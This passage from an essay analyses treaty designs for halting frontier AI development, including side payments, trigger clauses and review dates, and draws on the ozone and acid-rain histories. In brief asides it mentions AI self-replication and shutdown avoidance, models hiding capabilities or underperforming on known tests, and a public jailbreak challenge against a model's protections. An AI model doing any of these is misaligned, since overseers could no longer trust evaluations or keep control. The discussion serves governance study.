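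The evidence on whether civilian nuclear help encourages restraint is mixed. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that states that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, while those that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in 2020 that after India's 1974 nuclear test, most suppliers began to require treaty membership, and the prospect of help then persuaded some states to join. So technology seems to work better as an incentive when the supplier attaches conditions and can cut off the supply.

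Those conditions are harder to write for AI. Power reactors and bombs need different grades of fuel, and inspectors can measure the grade, but the same chips and training methods could serve a medical AI or a superintelligence project. Finished products, such as drugs or access to an AI system that runs on the supplier's own computers, would help the recipient less in a race than chips or training methods would. The supplier could also withdraw access if the recipient cheated.

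### Pretending not to worry

Any payment for restraint rewards a government for seeming unconcerned. In the payoff table, a state that puts the risk at 5% needs a payment of 7 to keep to an unenforced halt, but it can demand 15 by claiming to put the risk at 1%. A state that puts the risk at 20% needs no payment, but it can demand 15 by making the same claim.

Suppose both states privately put the risk at 20%, but one pretends to put it at 1% and demands a payment of 19 to halt. The bluffing state gets 84 if the other pays and 30 if the demand ruins the talks, compared with 65 if it is honest and both halt. Bluffing is worthwhile if the other state is at least 65% likely to pay. If a state can drop its demand after a refusal and still get the halt, it risks almost nothing by bluffing. But if both states bluff and neither backs down, they race and get 30 each, even though both wanted to halt.

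The paying state has its own reason to understate its fear. At a 20% risk estimate it would pay up to 23, and at 30% up to 43, so a rival that learned of the higher estimate could ask for more. This is awkward for its negotiators, who want to convince the other side both that AI is very dangerous and that their own government wouldn't pay much to stop it.

The loan from the start of this section can expose a state that understates its risk estimate, but only if that state expects the race to continue. The high-estimate state could ask to borrow 90 and repay 100 if humanity survives. A state that really puts the risk at 1% expects a profit of 9, while one that claims 1% but believes 20% expects to lose 10 and should refuse. But if the second state expects the loan to lead to a halt that makes survival almost certain, it expects a profit of nearly 10 and will lend.

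Intelligence about a government's spending on AI control could reveal more about its beliefs than its position in the talks does. A government that secretly fears AI would have to neglect the safety of its own systems to keep pretending otherwise, which is dangerous if the fear is justified. This evidence is also imperfect, because a government might neglect safety for other reasons.

*Using Economic Forces to Conserve Nature* (2015) reports criticism that Costa Rica's conservation payments to landowners went to people who had no intention of converting their land. Similarly, a government might collect money for cancelling an AI project that it was never going to build.

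### Whether it is wrong to pay

Paying a government not to endanger everyone can look like giving in to extortion. A forest owner who is paid not to log has some claim to the timber, but no government has a right to risk the lives of people in other countries. A payment of 19 also leaves the state that dismisses the danger with 84 and the state that takes it seriously with only 46.

Whether the payment is compensation or extortion depends largely on whether the low estimate is sincere. An extortionist threatens something that both sides know is harmful. A government that sincerely puts the risk at 1% thinks it is giving up medicines, growth and security to calm a nervous rival, so it has a reasonable case for compensation. In the example, an enforceable halt leaves it only 3 worse off than a mutual race, which justifies a payment of about 3. Without enforcement, it would need another 12 or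 more to remove its temptation to cheat, and that is much harder to defend as compensation.

Refusing on principle is also dangerous, because the high-estimate state believes the race that follows has a one in five chance of ending in catastrophe. People outside both countries share that danger and have no say in the decision. It seems hard to justify exposing them to it just to avoid rewarding a reckless government.

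Sanctions would remove the need for a reward. Scher and colleagues propose economic sanctions where states need a stronger incentive to join a halt led by the United States and China. In the payoff table, a penalty of 15 for racing would give the low-estimate state the same incentive to halt as a payment of 15. But the state would then get 65 from the halt, less than the 68 it expects from an unpunished race, so it would be submitting to a threat. Small countries may have to submit, but the United States or China can retaliate. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) finds that both rewards and sanctions between competing developers can make safe conduct worthwhile in an idealised race, if regulators avoid overusing them.

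A more serious objection to paying for restraint is that it may encourage people to create more danger so that they can be paid to stop. In Harstad's model, the owner gains by making destruction more profitable, because the buyer then becomes more likely to pay. A government that expected payment for restraint could likewise build data centres to be paid to leave them idle, and other governments could start projects of their own. Harstad takes the threatened resource as given and doesn't study whether paying to protect it encourages people to threaten others.

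A treaty can discourage states from building data centres to get larger payments by basing those payments on the computing capacity each state had on a date before the talks began. A government that saw the talks coming could still build early.

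## Treaty clauses that take effect when agreed warning signs appear

A trigger clause tightens or relaxes a treaty's obligations when a specified observable event occurs. Two governments that disagree about AI can both accept such a clause because each expects a different outcome.

Suppose a treaty lets both states develop AI until a particular warning sign appears, then requires both to halt. The halt would lower the low-estimate state's payoff by 20. If that state gives the sign a 5% chance of appearing, it expects the clause to lower its payoff by only 1. The halt would raise the high-estimate state's payoff by 35, as in the earlier payoff table. If that state gives the sign a 50% chance, it expects the clause to raise its payoff by 17.5.

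Under an immediate halt, the high-estimate state would gain 1.75 units for every unit the low-estimate state gives up. Under the clause, it would gain 17.5 units per unit given up, because it considers the warning sign ten times as likely as the low-estimate state does. The figure for the clause assumes that the sign appears early enough for a halt to work and that the low-estimate state then keeps its promise.

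### A carbon tax that follows the temperature

The clearest design of this kind comes from the dispute over climate change. In *Let policy follow science* (2007), the economist Ross McKitrick proposed a carbon tax that rises and falls with the temperature of the air over the tropics. National Review quotes his formula:

tax per tonne of carbon dioxide = $20 × average temperature anomaly over three years

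The anomaly is how many degrees Celsius warmer the air is than a reference level, averaged over two satellite records. At the time, the formula gave a tax of $4.70. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) expected this part of the atmosphere to warm by 0.2 to 1.2 degrees each decade, which would add $4 to $24 to the tax. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, McKitrick argues that climate activists should accept the low starting rate because, by their own account, it will rise quickly.

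A sceptic expects the same tax to stay low. McKitrick, himself a sceptic, expected it to "start low and gradually taper off". In his later essay, *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions* (2013), the tax starts at about $10 and rises above $200 by 2100 if the highest warming forecasts are right. The revenue would pay for cuts in income tax.

The tax could change behaviour before the temperature rises. A company building a power station cares about the tax ten years from now, so it has to decide which climate forecast to believe. McKitrick also liked a colleague's idea of a market in contracts that cover future tax bills. A scientist who foresaw sudden warming could buy them while they were cheap, and everyone else could infer from the price what informed people expected.

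He chose the tropical air because climate models predict that carbon dioxide warms it early and strongly, while other causes affect it less. *A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities* (2011) sets out conditions under which a tax based on such a measurement can approximate the ideal tax, even if nobody knows how long emissions take to do their damage.

The economist Robert Murphy replied on the energy blog MasterResource that no version of the formula could satisfy both sides. The tax has to start low or sceptics will reject it, so it has to climb steeply if the danger is real. But a steep formula would also change the tax too much in response to natural variation. A single year that was 0.3 degrees warmer by chance would add $2 to the tax under McKitrick's formula, and $10 under a formula five times as steep. Natural cooling could also hide real warming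 for five years. Murphy also doubted that Congress would ever cut the tax if temperatures fell.

McKitrick answered that averaging over one to three years removes most of the noise, and that other climate policies don't respond to new evidence at all. This is a fair defence for a slow problem like warming, where a few years' delay does harm without being fatal, but the same delay could be fatal with AI.

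Temperature also changes gradually, and no government can hide it. AI warning signs lack both advantages, because a new model can be far more capable than the last one and AI companies run most tests of their own systems. Negotiators could still borrow the idea of adjusting in steps, for example by halving the permitted size of training runs each time one of several agreed signs appears. A false alarm would then do less harm than if it triggered a full halt.

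### Expiry dates and escape clauses

Most treaties deal with an uncertain future more simply, by expiring. Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains but learn from experience. The less they know at the start, the more they want a short agreement they can renegotiate. Random variation in the results discourages renegotiation, presumably because the parties then learn less from experience. Her follow-up, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), describes a fixed term as insurance and finds support for this in a random sample of treaties. In *The Continent of International Law*, she reports that just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80% of economic ones have an end date.

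The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows how an end date can get rivals to sign. It gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing harvests wanted room to expand. They settled on a limited term, after which they would renegotiate.

An end date limits how much a state that considers catastrophe unlikely can lose from a halt on AI. But the halt then ends whether or not AI has become safer, and if new talks fail, the race to develop it resumes.

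Trade agreements often include escape clauses, which let a government temporarily break a promise if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Rosendorff and Milner show that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting when governments may face sudden pressure at home. The penalty has to be high enough to discourage routine use but low enough that a government in real trouble will accept it rather than leave the agreement.

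In the payoff table, the low-estimate state gains 15 by racing while its rival holds back, so a penalty below 15 for using the escape clause would not deter it. A bigger difficulty is that a state that uses a six-month escape to train a more capable model keeps the model afterwards, whereas a government can remove a temporary tariff. Escape clauses therefore suit duties such as reporting deadlines better than they suit a ban on training.

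Vague wording can also prolong an agreement. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that favour one party, although nobody knows which one at first. Each party stays until it is convinced that the other is favoured. Vagueness slows this learning, so the agreement lasts longer. Two governments might likewise sign a treaty to halt "if AI becomes dangerous", each confident that events will support its own reading. They would then have to argue about what "dangerous" means when they most needed to act.

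### Triggers in proposals for AI

The simplest AI version is the if-then commitment, under which a developer whose model shows a specified dangerous capability must have specified safeguards in place or stop. Leading AI companies have adopted safety policies like this, but a company can rewrite its own policy. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine these models, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A state that considers AI safe could sign, expecting the audits to confirm this.

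Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject waiting for a warning sign, and their draft treaty bans large training runs from the start. They argue that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, they say, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more intrusive inspection. In their view, waiting also gives AI chips time to spread and makes secret facilities more likely.

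One proposal describes six stages that could lead to safe superintelligence, beginning with joint declarations and information exchanges between the United States and China. The full treaty comes in the fourth stage. But the early stages advance when political will grows, not when a specified event occurs, so a sceptical government can't agree to them on the expectation that the event will never happen.

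A treaty can also begin with a halt and relax it when evidence of safety appears. If a state loses 4 for each year of a halt, a low-estimate state that expects to meet the condition within a year expects to lose at most 4, while the high-estimate state may expect the same halt to last much longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines how to write such conditions. It reviews eight treaty regimes, covering nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none lists criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most only provide a way for a dissatisfied member to leave.

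The paper rates possible conditions by how accurately they track the real danger and how easily the parties can verify them. A period without AI incidents is easy to verify but only moderately accurate, partly because someone who wants the limits to stay could cause an incident. Progress in safety research is more accurate but harder to verify. For example, a company might have to show that nobody can trick its model into giving harmful answers. In one study, testers spent 3,000 hours trying, and none defeated the protections on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

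Because such conditions are hard to write, the paper recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose them. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the halt for two years or end it. Any state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre.

The paper assumes that signatories hold similar beliefs, but it also predicts that some will worry more than others. The default then determines who gains from a deadlock. Under the five-year plan, a state with a low estimate of the risk can end the halt by refusing both the conditions and the extension. Scher and colleagues' treaty has no end date, and amending it requires consensus on a council led by the United States and China, so a member with a high estimate can keep the halt in place by blocking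 amendments. A country can leave that treaty after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them unusable.

### Review dates when computing power keeps growing

Under both plans, the main reviews are years away. Scher and colleagues call for a conference every three years, but *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that a pause could fail well before then.

In that model, both countries freeze their AI capabilities but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. It needs 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

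Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes development and both end up in the race. A country therefore no longer gains by cheating once inspectors have a 32% chance of catching it in time. As the time available to catch a cheat shrinks, inspection has to become more intensive to keep the chance at 32%. After about 19 months, inspection costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

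| Change to the model | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot begin |

The payoffs are invented, so the exact months mean little, but the clock runs in the same direction in each case. A treaty could therefore schedule reviews by how much computing power exists instead of by the calendar. Limiting chip production, which Scher and colleagues' draft permits, would also slow the clock.

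The result depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather let a cheating rival go ahead than race against it, so its threat to resume isn't believable. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement can then hold until about month 10. At 25%, the threat is believable immediately, but the agreement is worth so little that it can hold for only about three days. The model gives both countries the same estimate. If the leader's estimate were 75% and the follower's were 25%, no date would meet both conditions at the same inspection cost.

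### Signs that have already appeared

The exchange described at the start doesn't work if the warning sign has already appeared, because the low-estimate state would in effect be agreeing to halt at once. Several obvious candidate signs have already appeared.

| Possible trigger | Had it occurred by late 2026? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A training run above 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft | Yes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times as many | Better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations each year |
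| A modest number of AI incidents in a year | Yes. One database counted 370 in 2025 | People can stage incidents or fail to report them |
| AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies | Yes | The code may be routine |
| AI automates all machine learning engineering | Open to dispute | Companies control most of the evidence |
| AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Depends on the test and the pass mark | A model may hide what it can do |

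Loose wording would make other triggers useless too. A clause that took effect when "AI does scientific research" would arguably be in force already, since *Agreements Have a Clock* used Anthropic's Claude in 2026 to derive and check its algebra and write its simulation code.

An event can also seem unlikely until shortly before it happens. If a halt means a loss of 20, a government that shared the superforecasters' 2.3% estimate for the mathematics gold medal would have expected to lose about 0.5 by promising to halt when AI won one. By July 2025 it would have had to halt and lose the full 20. It would probably have objected that solving mathematics problems doesn't make AI dangerous, and many people who worry about AI would have agreed. A good trigger has to be an event that the low-estimate state considers unlikely but that would be alarming if it happened.

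### When the sign comes too late

A trigger clause protects the high-estimate state only if the warning sign appears in time. If it does so in 80% of dangerous cases, that state's estimate of catastrophe risk falls from 20% to 4%, but if it does so in only 40%, the estimate falls to 12%.

Governments also need time to carry out the halt. Scher and colleagues plan to bring clusters of more than 10,000 high-end AI chips under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters the treaty covers would take up to two years. Even this schedule assumes that governments have started tracking chips before the treaty takes effect.

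It would therefore make sense for the parties to register chips and test inspection methods as soon as they sign the treaty, and delay only the halt until the warning sign appears. The state with the lower estimate of catastrophe risk would find this less attractive, because it would pay for inspections even if the sign never appeared.

### When the parties read the sign differently

The two governments may interpret the same evidence in opposite ways, so the treaty should specify the test, the pass mark and who runs the test. It also needs a rule for when results conflict. McKitrick's tax proposal averaged two satellite records, but by his account the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt still objected that no available record was good enough to set a tax.

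Suppose each country has an institute that runs the 80%-accurate warning-sign test described earlier, and the two institutes' errors are independent. In the table, as before, the low-estimate state loses 20 from a halt.

| Rule for starting the halt | Dangerous cases it catches | Low-estimate state's expected cost | That state's estimate once the halt starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either institute finds the sign | 96% | 7.3 | 2.6% |
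| One chosen institute finds the sign | 80% | 4.1 | 3.9% |
| Both institutes find the sign | 64% | 0.9 | 14% |

The high-estimate state would prefer the first rule because it misses the fewest dangerous cases. The low-estimate state would much rather sign the third, because it sees only a 4.6% chance that this rule would lead to a halt. Another advantage of the third rule is that two positive results would raise the low-estimate state's own estimate above its 8.5% threshold.

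### When a party avoids measuring

A trigger clause, like the contingent payment discussed earlier, gives a state a reason not to look for the warning sign. One remedy is to treat a missing test result as a positive one. Under the third rule in the table, the low-estimate state would lose 0.9 in expectation if it took the tests and the full 20 if it skipped them.

Scher and colleagues would let an international technical body require tests and have its own officials run them. They would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum abroad. These measures are more useful against a government that hides a model than against a company that trains a model to do badly on a known test. Inspectors could keep some test questions secret, but then governments would be agreeing to a trigger they couldn't fully examine.

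### When the low-estimate state refuses

If the sign appears, the state with the low risk estimate may refuse to halt, because a single positive result would still leave it better off cheating. In this example, that state would want to comply only if the sign were at least nine times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

A test of AI capability may fail this requirement even if it works perfectly. A government may consider a result unlikely because it expects AI to progress slowly, not because it thinks the result would be a sign of danger. If progress turns out to be fast, that government learns that AI is more valuable than it thought just when the treaty requires it to stop development.

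A new government may also be in power by the time the warning sign appears. The officials who considered the sign unlikely would then not have to explain the halt to voters. *Re-election and Renegotiation*, by Buisseret and Bernhardt, studies negotiations in which one side may lose an election and its successor may not honour the deal. It cites the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as recent examples.

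One safeguard is a deposit that a state loses if it refuses to comply when the clause takes effect. At an estimate of 3.9%, the low-estimate state gains about 9 by refusing, so a deposit of 10 with a neutral party would be enough. A state that intends to comply loses only the interest. A powerful country might still decide it could recover the money by other means.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out. Each country could fit its AI chips with switches that let the other shut them down permanently, or both could use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing the chips' licences. A trigger clause could leave these controls unused until the warning sign appeared, but the governments would have to install them when they signed, while the low-estimate state still thought nobody would ever use them.

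## Whether shared scientific and intelligence assessments have moved governments

A shared assessment is a report on risk that governments produce jointly, or that comes from a body several of them recognise. It is meant to change governments' estimates of the risk, whereas contingent contracts, side payments and trigger clauses are meant to secure agreement without changing them. Governments have tried shared assessments for ozone depletion, acid rain, climate change and the threat of an invasion, and scientists tried one for nuclear war.

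It is hard to tell whether an assessment has changed a government's estimate of the risk, because its policy can change while its estimate does not. In the earlier example, each state loses 5 from mutual restraint and wants an enforceable treaty only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above 2.5%. If each state lost only 1, that threshold would fall to 0.5%, and the low-estimate state would sign while still putting the risk at 1%. A historian might then wrongly credit a scientific report published that year. A historian could just as easily overlook a report that did change the state's estimate. If the loss stayed at 5 and a report raised the estimate from 1% to 2%, the state would still be below the 2.5% threshold, and outsiders would see no change.

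### Experiments with negotiators and officials

The cleanest evidence comes from asking officials for their estimates before and after showing them an assessment. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues did this at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris, as they report in *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. They interviewed 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators and eight of them heads of delegations. Each person estimated the probability that global warming by 2100 would fall into each of four ranges. The researchers then showed them forecasts from 30 climate models for one emissions path and asked for new probabilities for that path.

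About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it and 18% did not move. The average gap between the policymakers and the models shrank by a little over a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32 on the researchers' measure of distance. Negotiators ended up further from the models than other policymakers did. Business students who had spent months preparing for a simulated climate negotiation started with views similar to the policymakers' and moved further towards the models.

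Bosetti and colleagues suspect that negotiators avoid giving a number that departs from their country's position, even in a private interview. Overconfidence is a less likely reason, since the negotiators were about as confident in their first answers as the other policymakers. But the first question left emissions after 2030 open while the second fixed them, so some people who seemed to ignore the models may have doubted that emissions would follow the assumed path.

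Two details matter for treaties on AI. Only 18% of the policymakers gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so a contract that relies on each government's exact probability may need figures its negotiators can't supply. The median policymaker at the conference gave an 8% probability to warming of less than 2°C, yet the conference ended with a commitment to hold warming well below 2°C. That commitment was a goal rather than a forecast, and anyone who inferred the delegates' beliefs from it would have been badly wrong.

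Officials in other fields also shift their views part of the way toward new evidence. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 162 officials, aid workers and researchers at development-bank workshops. Each participant gave probabilities for the range of effects an aid programme might have, saw randomly varied study results, and answered again. Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to how precise a result was. They ended up overconfident, with ranges 31% narrower than Bayes' rule would give. An assessment of catastrophe risk is mostly bad news, so the bias toward good news would probably reduce its influence.

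The officials knew the programmes less well than the researchers did but began more confident. All three groups then updated their beliefs in much the same way. Vivalt and Coville infer that the groups began with different beliefs because they had seen different evidence. If governments also disagree for that reason, a shared assessment is more likely to move them than if they disagreed because they reason differently.

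Of these studies, only *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) follows officials from evidence to policy. In one experiment, the researchers showed Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, the results of trials of early-childhood programmes. On average the officials' beliefs moved towards the results, though about a quarter did not change their beliefs. In a separate experiment with 1,818 mayors, the researchers invited a random half to a 45-minute session on reminder letters for taxpayers, and about 38% of those invited came. Attending raised the chance that a mayor's town was using the letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, from 32%. Averaged over all the mayors invited, the increase was about 4 points. The letters are cheap and easy to send, and a government would need far more persuading to halt its most advanced AI projects.

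*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) found that American state and local policymakers moved towards expert findings whether or not those findings suited their party. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the result almost exactly. *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* (Daniel Bergan and colleagues, Good Authority) describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials, in which strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale and weak evidence hardly changed it.

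European results are less encouraging. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports experiments in six Western democracies with 3,500 mayors and councillors, most of whom treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, poor evidence persuaded them as much as good evidence did. Danish city councillors had to read a simple table and say whether a public or a private supplier had more satisfied users. Between 84% and 98% of those whose politics fitted the correct answer got it right, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose politics conflicted with it. In a further test, giving them more figures tended to widen the gap.

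The source of advice also matters to policymakers. In a choice experiment by Vivalt, Coville and Kc, in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, policymakers accepted a programme with an estimated effect on school enrolment 5 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. A government may similarly trust a report more if its own scientists helped to write it.

None of these officials had to judge a danger that a rival state had an interest in exaggerating. Evidence on how officials judge such dangers comes from historical cases, in which assessments were not randomly assigned.

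### How experts gain influence, and the case that costs matter more

The standard account of expert influence is Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on what he calls epistemic communities. These are networks of recognised specialists who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. In his account, officials facing a technical problem they don't understand can't tell where their country's interests lie, so they turn to the specialists, who explain the causes and suggest policies. If the specialists then win posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes part of routine policymaking. Officials they have persuaded in one country may also persuade those in another.

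Haas accepts that power limits the influence of experts. John Ikenberry, who contributed to the same journal issue, studied economic planning after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights. The theory also depends on specialists agreeing with each other. AI experts fell into two camps in Field's survey, so they could give two governments different accounts of where those governments' interests lie.

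The Global Environmental Assessments project, based at Harvard, asked why a few assessments influence policy and most don't. Its 2006 volume, edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson, concluded that an assessment influences a government only if that government sees it as salient, credible and legitimate. A salient assessment answers a question the government faces, a credible one is technically sound, and a legitimate one is made by people who treat the government's interests and views fairly. Two governments can judge the same report differently on each count. Improving one quality may also harm another. For example, adding government nominees to a panel may make it more legitimate but less credible among scientists. The project also found that how an assessment was made often mattered more than the final document.

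Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, offer a simpler explanation. A country pushes for a strict environmental treaty if pollution would hurt it badly and it can cut pollution cheaply, and resists one if pollution would do it little harm and cuts would be expensive. When technology makes the cuts cheaper, reluctant countries start to support the treaty without anyone having to persuade them.

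These explanations overlap, because Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that governments act on the harm they perceive, and science can change that perception. In the terms used earlier, falling costs lower a state's threshold, while assessments change its estimate. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where only the threshold or only the estimate changed.

| Case | Who made the assessment | The doubters' view before | Their view afterwards | What else changed |
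|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | International panels under American leadership | European Community: the harm is unproved | Agreed to a full phase-out in 1989 | Firms saw profit in substitutes |
| Acid rain, North America | Joint US–Canadian working groups | US government: too uncertain to justify cuts | Much the same until the late 1980s | New leaders in Washington, cheaper cuts |
| Acid rain, Europe | A shared monitoring network and computer model | British government: doubted its share of the damage | Accepted it in 1986 | Gas replaced coal |
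| Climate | A panel whose summaries governments approve | US government: the science is unsettled | Accepted in 2001 that people had raised greenhouse gas levels, still refused the treaty | Clean energy became cheaper later |
| Nuclear winter | American and Soviet scientists, then an international committee | Both leaders already feared nuclear war | Both cited the finding | Soviet economic trouble, a new leader |
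| Invasion of Ukraine | American and British intelligence | France and Germany: a full invasion is unlikely | Changed only as the invasion began | Russia kept adding troops |

### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and they seemed safe. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States soon banned most CFC sprays, but European governments did not follow.

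The scientific findings then became less alarming before they became more so. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that a US National Academy of Sciences report predicted that 16% of the ozone would eventually disappear, but the Academy's 1982 and 1983 reports cut the figure to between 2% and 4%. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. Satellites had missed the drop because their software discarded readings that far below what the models predicted.

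Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate how weak the evidence had been. He said that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and that the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly that might have natural causes.

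In March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, an international group of scientists called the Ozone Trends Panel showed that ozone had already thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, and that CFCs were the cause. Scientific assessments and treaty changes then alternated. A chronology by WMO and UNEP, the UN's weather and environment agencies, lists a new assessment in 1989, a stricter treaty in 1990 and another assessment in 1991. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90.

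Benedick thinks the treaty would have been impossible without an accepted body of data, which about 150 scientists from several countries had compiled in 1984 and 1985. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) adds that the specialists briefed manufacturers as well as governments and affected the timing of the rules.

Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs but earned little from them. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price, but nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont also expected strict rules at home that would not bind its European competitors. It announced its support for international limits in 1986. European producers suspected that it had made a breakthrough in substitutes, so its change of position gave them little evidence about the danger. These producers had considerable influence,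 and Benedick's team once found an official European Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, likewise concludes that leading chemical firms shaped governments' positions, first against a binding treaty and later in favour of one.

The timing of DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs helps to separate the influence of evidence from that of profit. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The market for substitutes can hardly have changed in those three weeks. The company had its own atmospheric scientists, who could check the panel's work. The assessment seems to have determined when DuPont gave up CFCs, while the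 prospect of selling substitutes made the decision acceptable to the company.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta find that vulnerability and costs predicted most countries' positions on ozone. Science could still have mattered, because without the research nobody would have known they were vulnerable. But governments accepted a moderate limit while they still disagreed, then set up panels to review the evidence and tightened the limit when the evidence came in. This order of events gives little support to the hope that a shared assessment will bring governments to negotiate. They had time to proceed this way because ozone thins over decades and recovers once the chlorine clears. A government that fears a sudden loss of control over AI can't count on having time to tighten a moderate first limit.

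### Acid rain on two continents

Sulphur from power stations turns rain acidic, which kills fish and may damage forests hundreds of miles away. In 1980 the United States and Canada agreed to negotiate a treaty and set up joint working groups of scientists and officials to provide its factual basis.

The groups agreed on much of the chemistry but disagreed about how much acid the lakes could take, which was the question that mattered for policy. The Canadian members wanted a limit of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare a year. The American members, now working for the Reagan administration, said the evidence could not support any number. The governments could not agree on a joint review of the findings either, so each arranged its own. In 1983 the White House's reviewers recommended that the United States start cutting emissions despite the uncertainty, but the White House did not follow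 their advice.

That last step suggests that credibility was not the main obstacle. Canada received much more pollution than it could stop by itself, while the cost of cuts would fall on American coal miners and electricity users. The United States spent about ten years and half a billion dollars on a national assessment of acid rain, but the final reports came too late to shape the 1990 law that cut sulphur emissions. By then, President George H. W. Bush had promised to act, a senator from Maine had replaced one from coal-mining West Virginia as Senate majority leader, and low-sulphur coal and a market in emission permits had made the cuts cheaper. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's explanation fits this case well.

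European countries did more of the work together. Under a 1979 convention, they ran a common monitoring network that estimated how much of each country's sulphur fell on each of the others. A first protocol in 1985 required every member to cut sulphur pollution by the same 30%, and Britain refused to sign. A second protocol, in 1994, gave each country its own target. Negotiators worked out the targets with RAINS, a computer model from an institute near Vienna that Eastern and Western countries had founded together. Scientists in each country mapped how much acid their own soils and lakes could absorb, and the model calculated the cheapest set of cuts that would bring pollution closer to those limits. Britain signed the second protocol and agreed to an 80% cut by 2010.

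The British government had begun to change its mind years earlier, so the model does not fully explain the shift. From 1983 the British coal and electricity industries paid for a joint study of acidified lakes by the British, Norwegian and Swedish scientific academies. In 1986, before the study had finished, the government accepted that British emissions contributed to the damage in Scandinavia and approved equipment to clean the smoke at some large power stations. The results were probably harder to dismiss because the industries that doubted the problem had paid for the research and Britain's own leading academy had helped to run it. By 1994, however, newly privatised power companies were replacing coal with gas because gas was cheaper, so much of the promised cut in emissions would have happened anyway.

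West Germany's reversal is better evidence that beliefs can matter. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that its policy changed in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered. Their theory otherwise explains acid rain policy less well than ozone policy. It accounts for the countries that pushed for cuts, but most others stayed passive, whatever their costs and vulnerability.

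RAINS and the North American working groups also served different purposes. The working groups had to establish whether the United States should act, so every technical finding became part of that argument. RAINS helped governments that already intended to cut emissions divide the cuts between them. A joint model of AI risk might likewise be more useful for setting the terms of a halt than for persuading a reluctant government to agree to one.

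### Climate change: agreement on the science without agreement on policy

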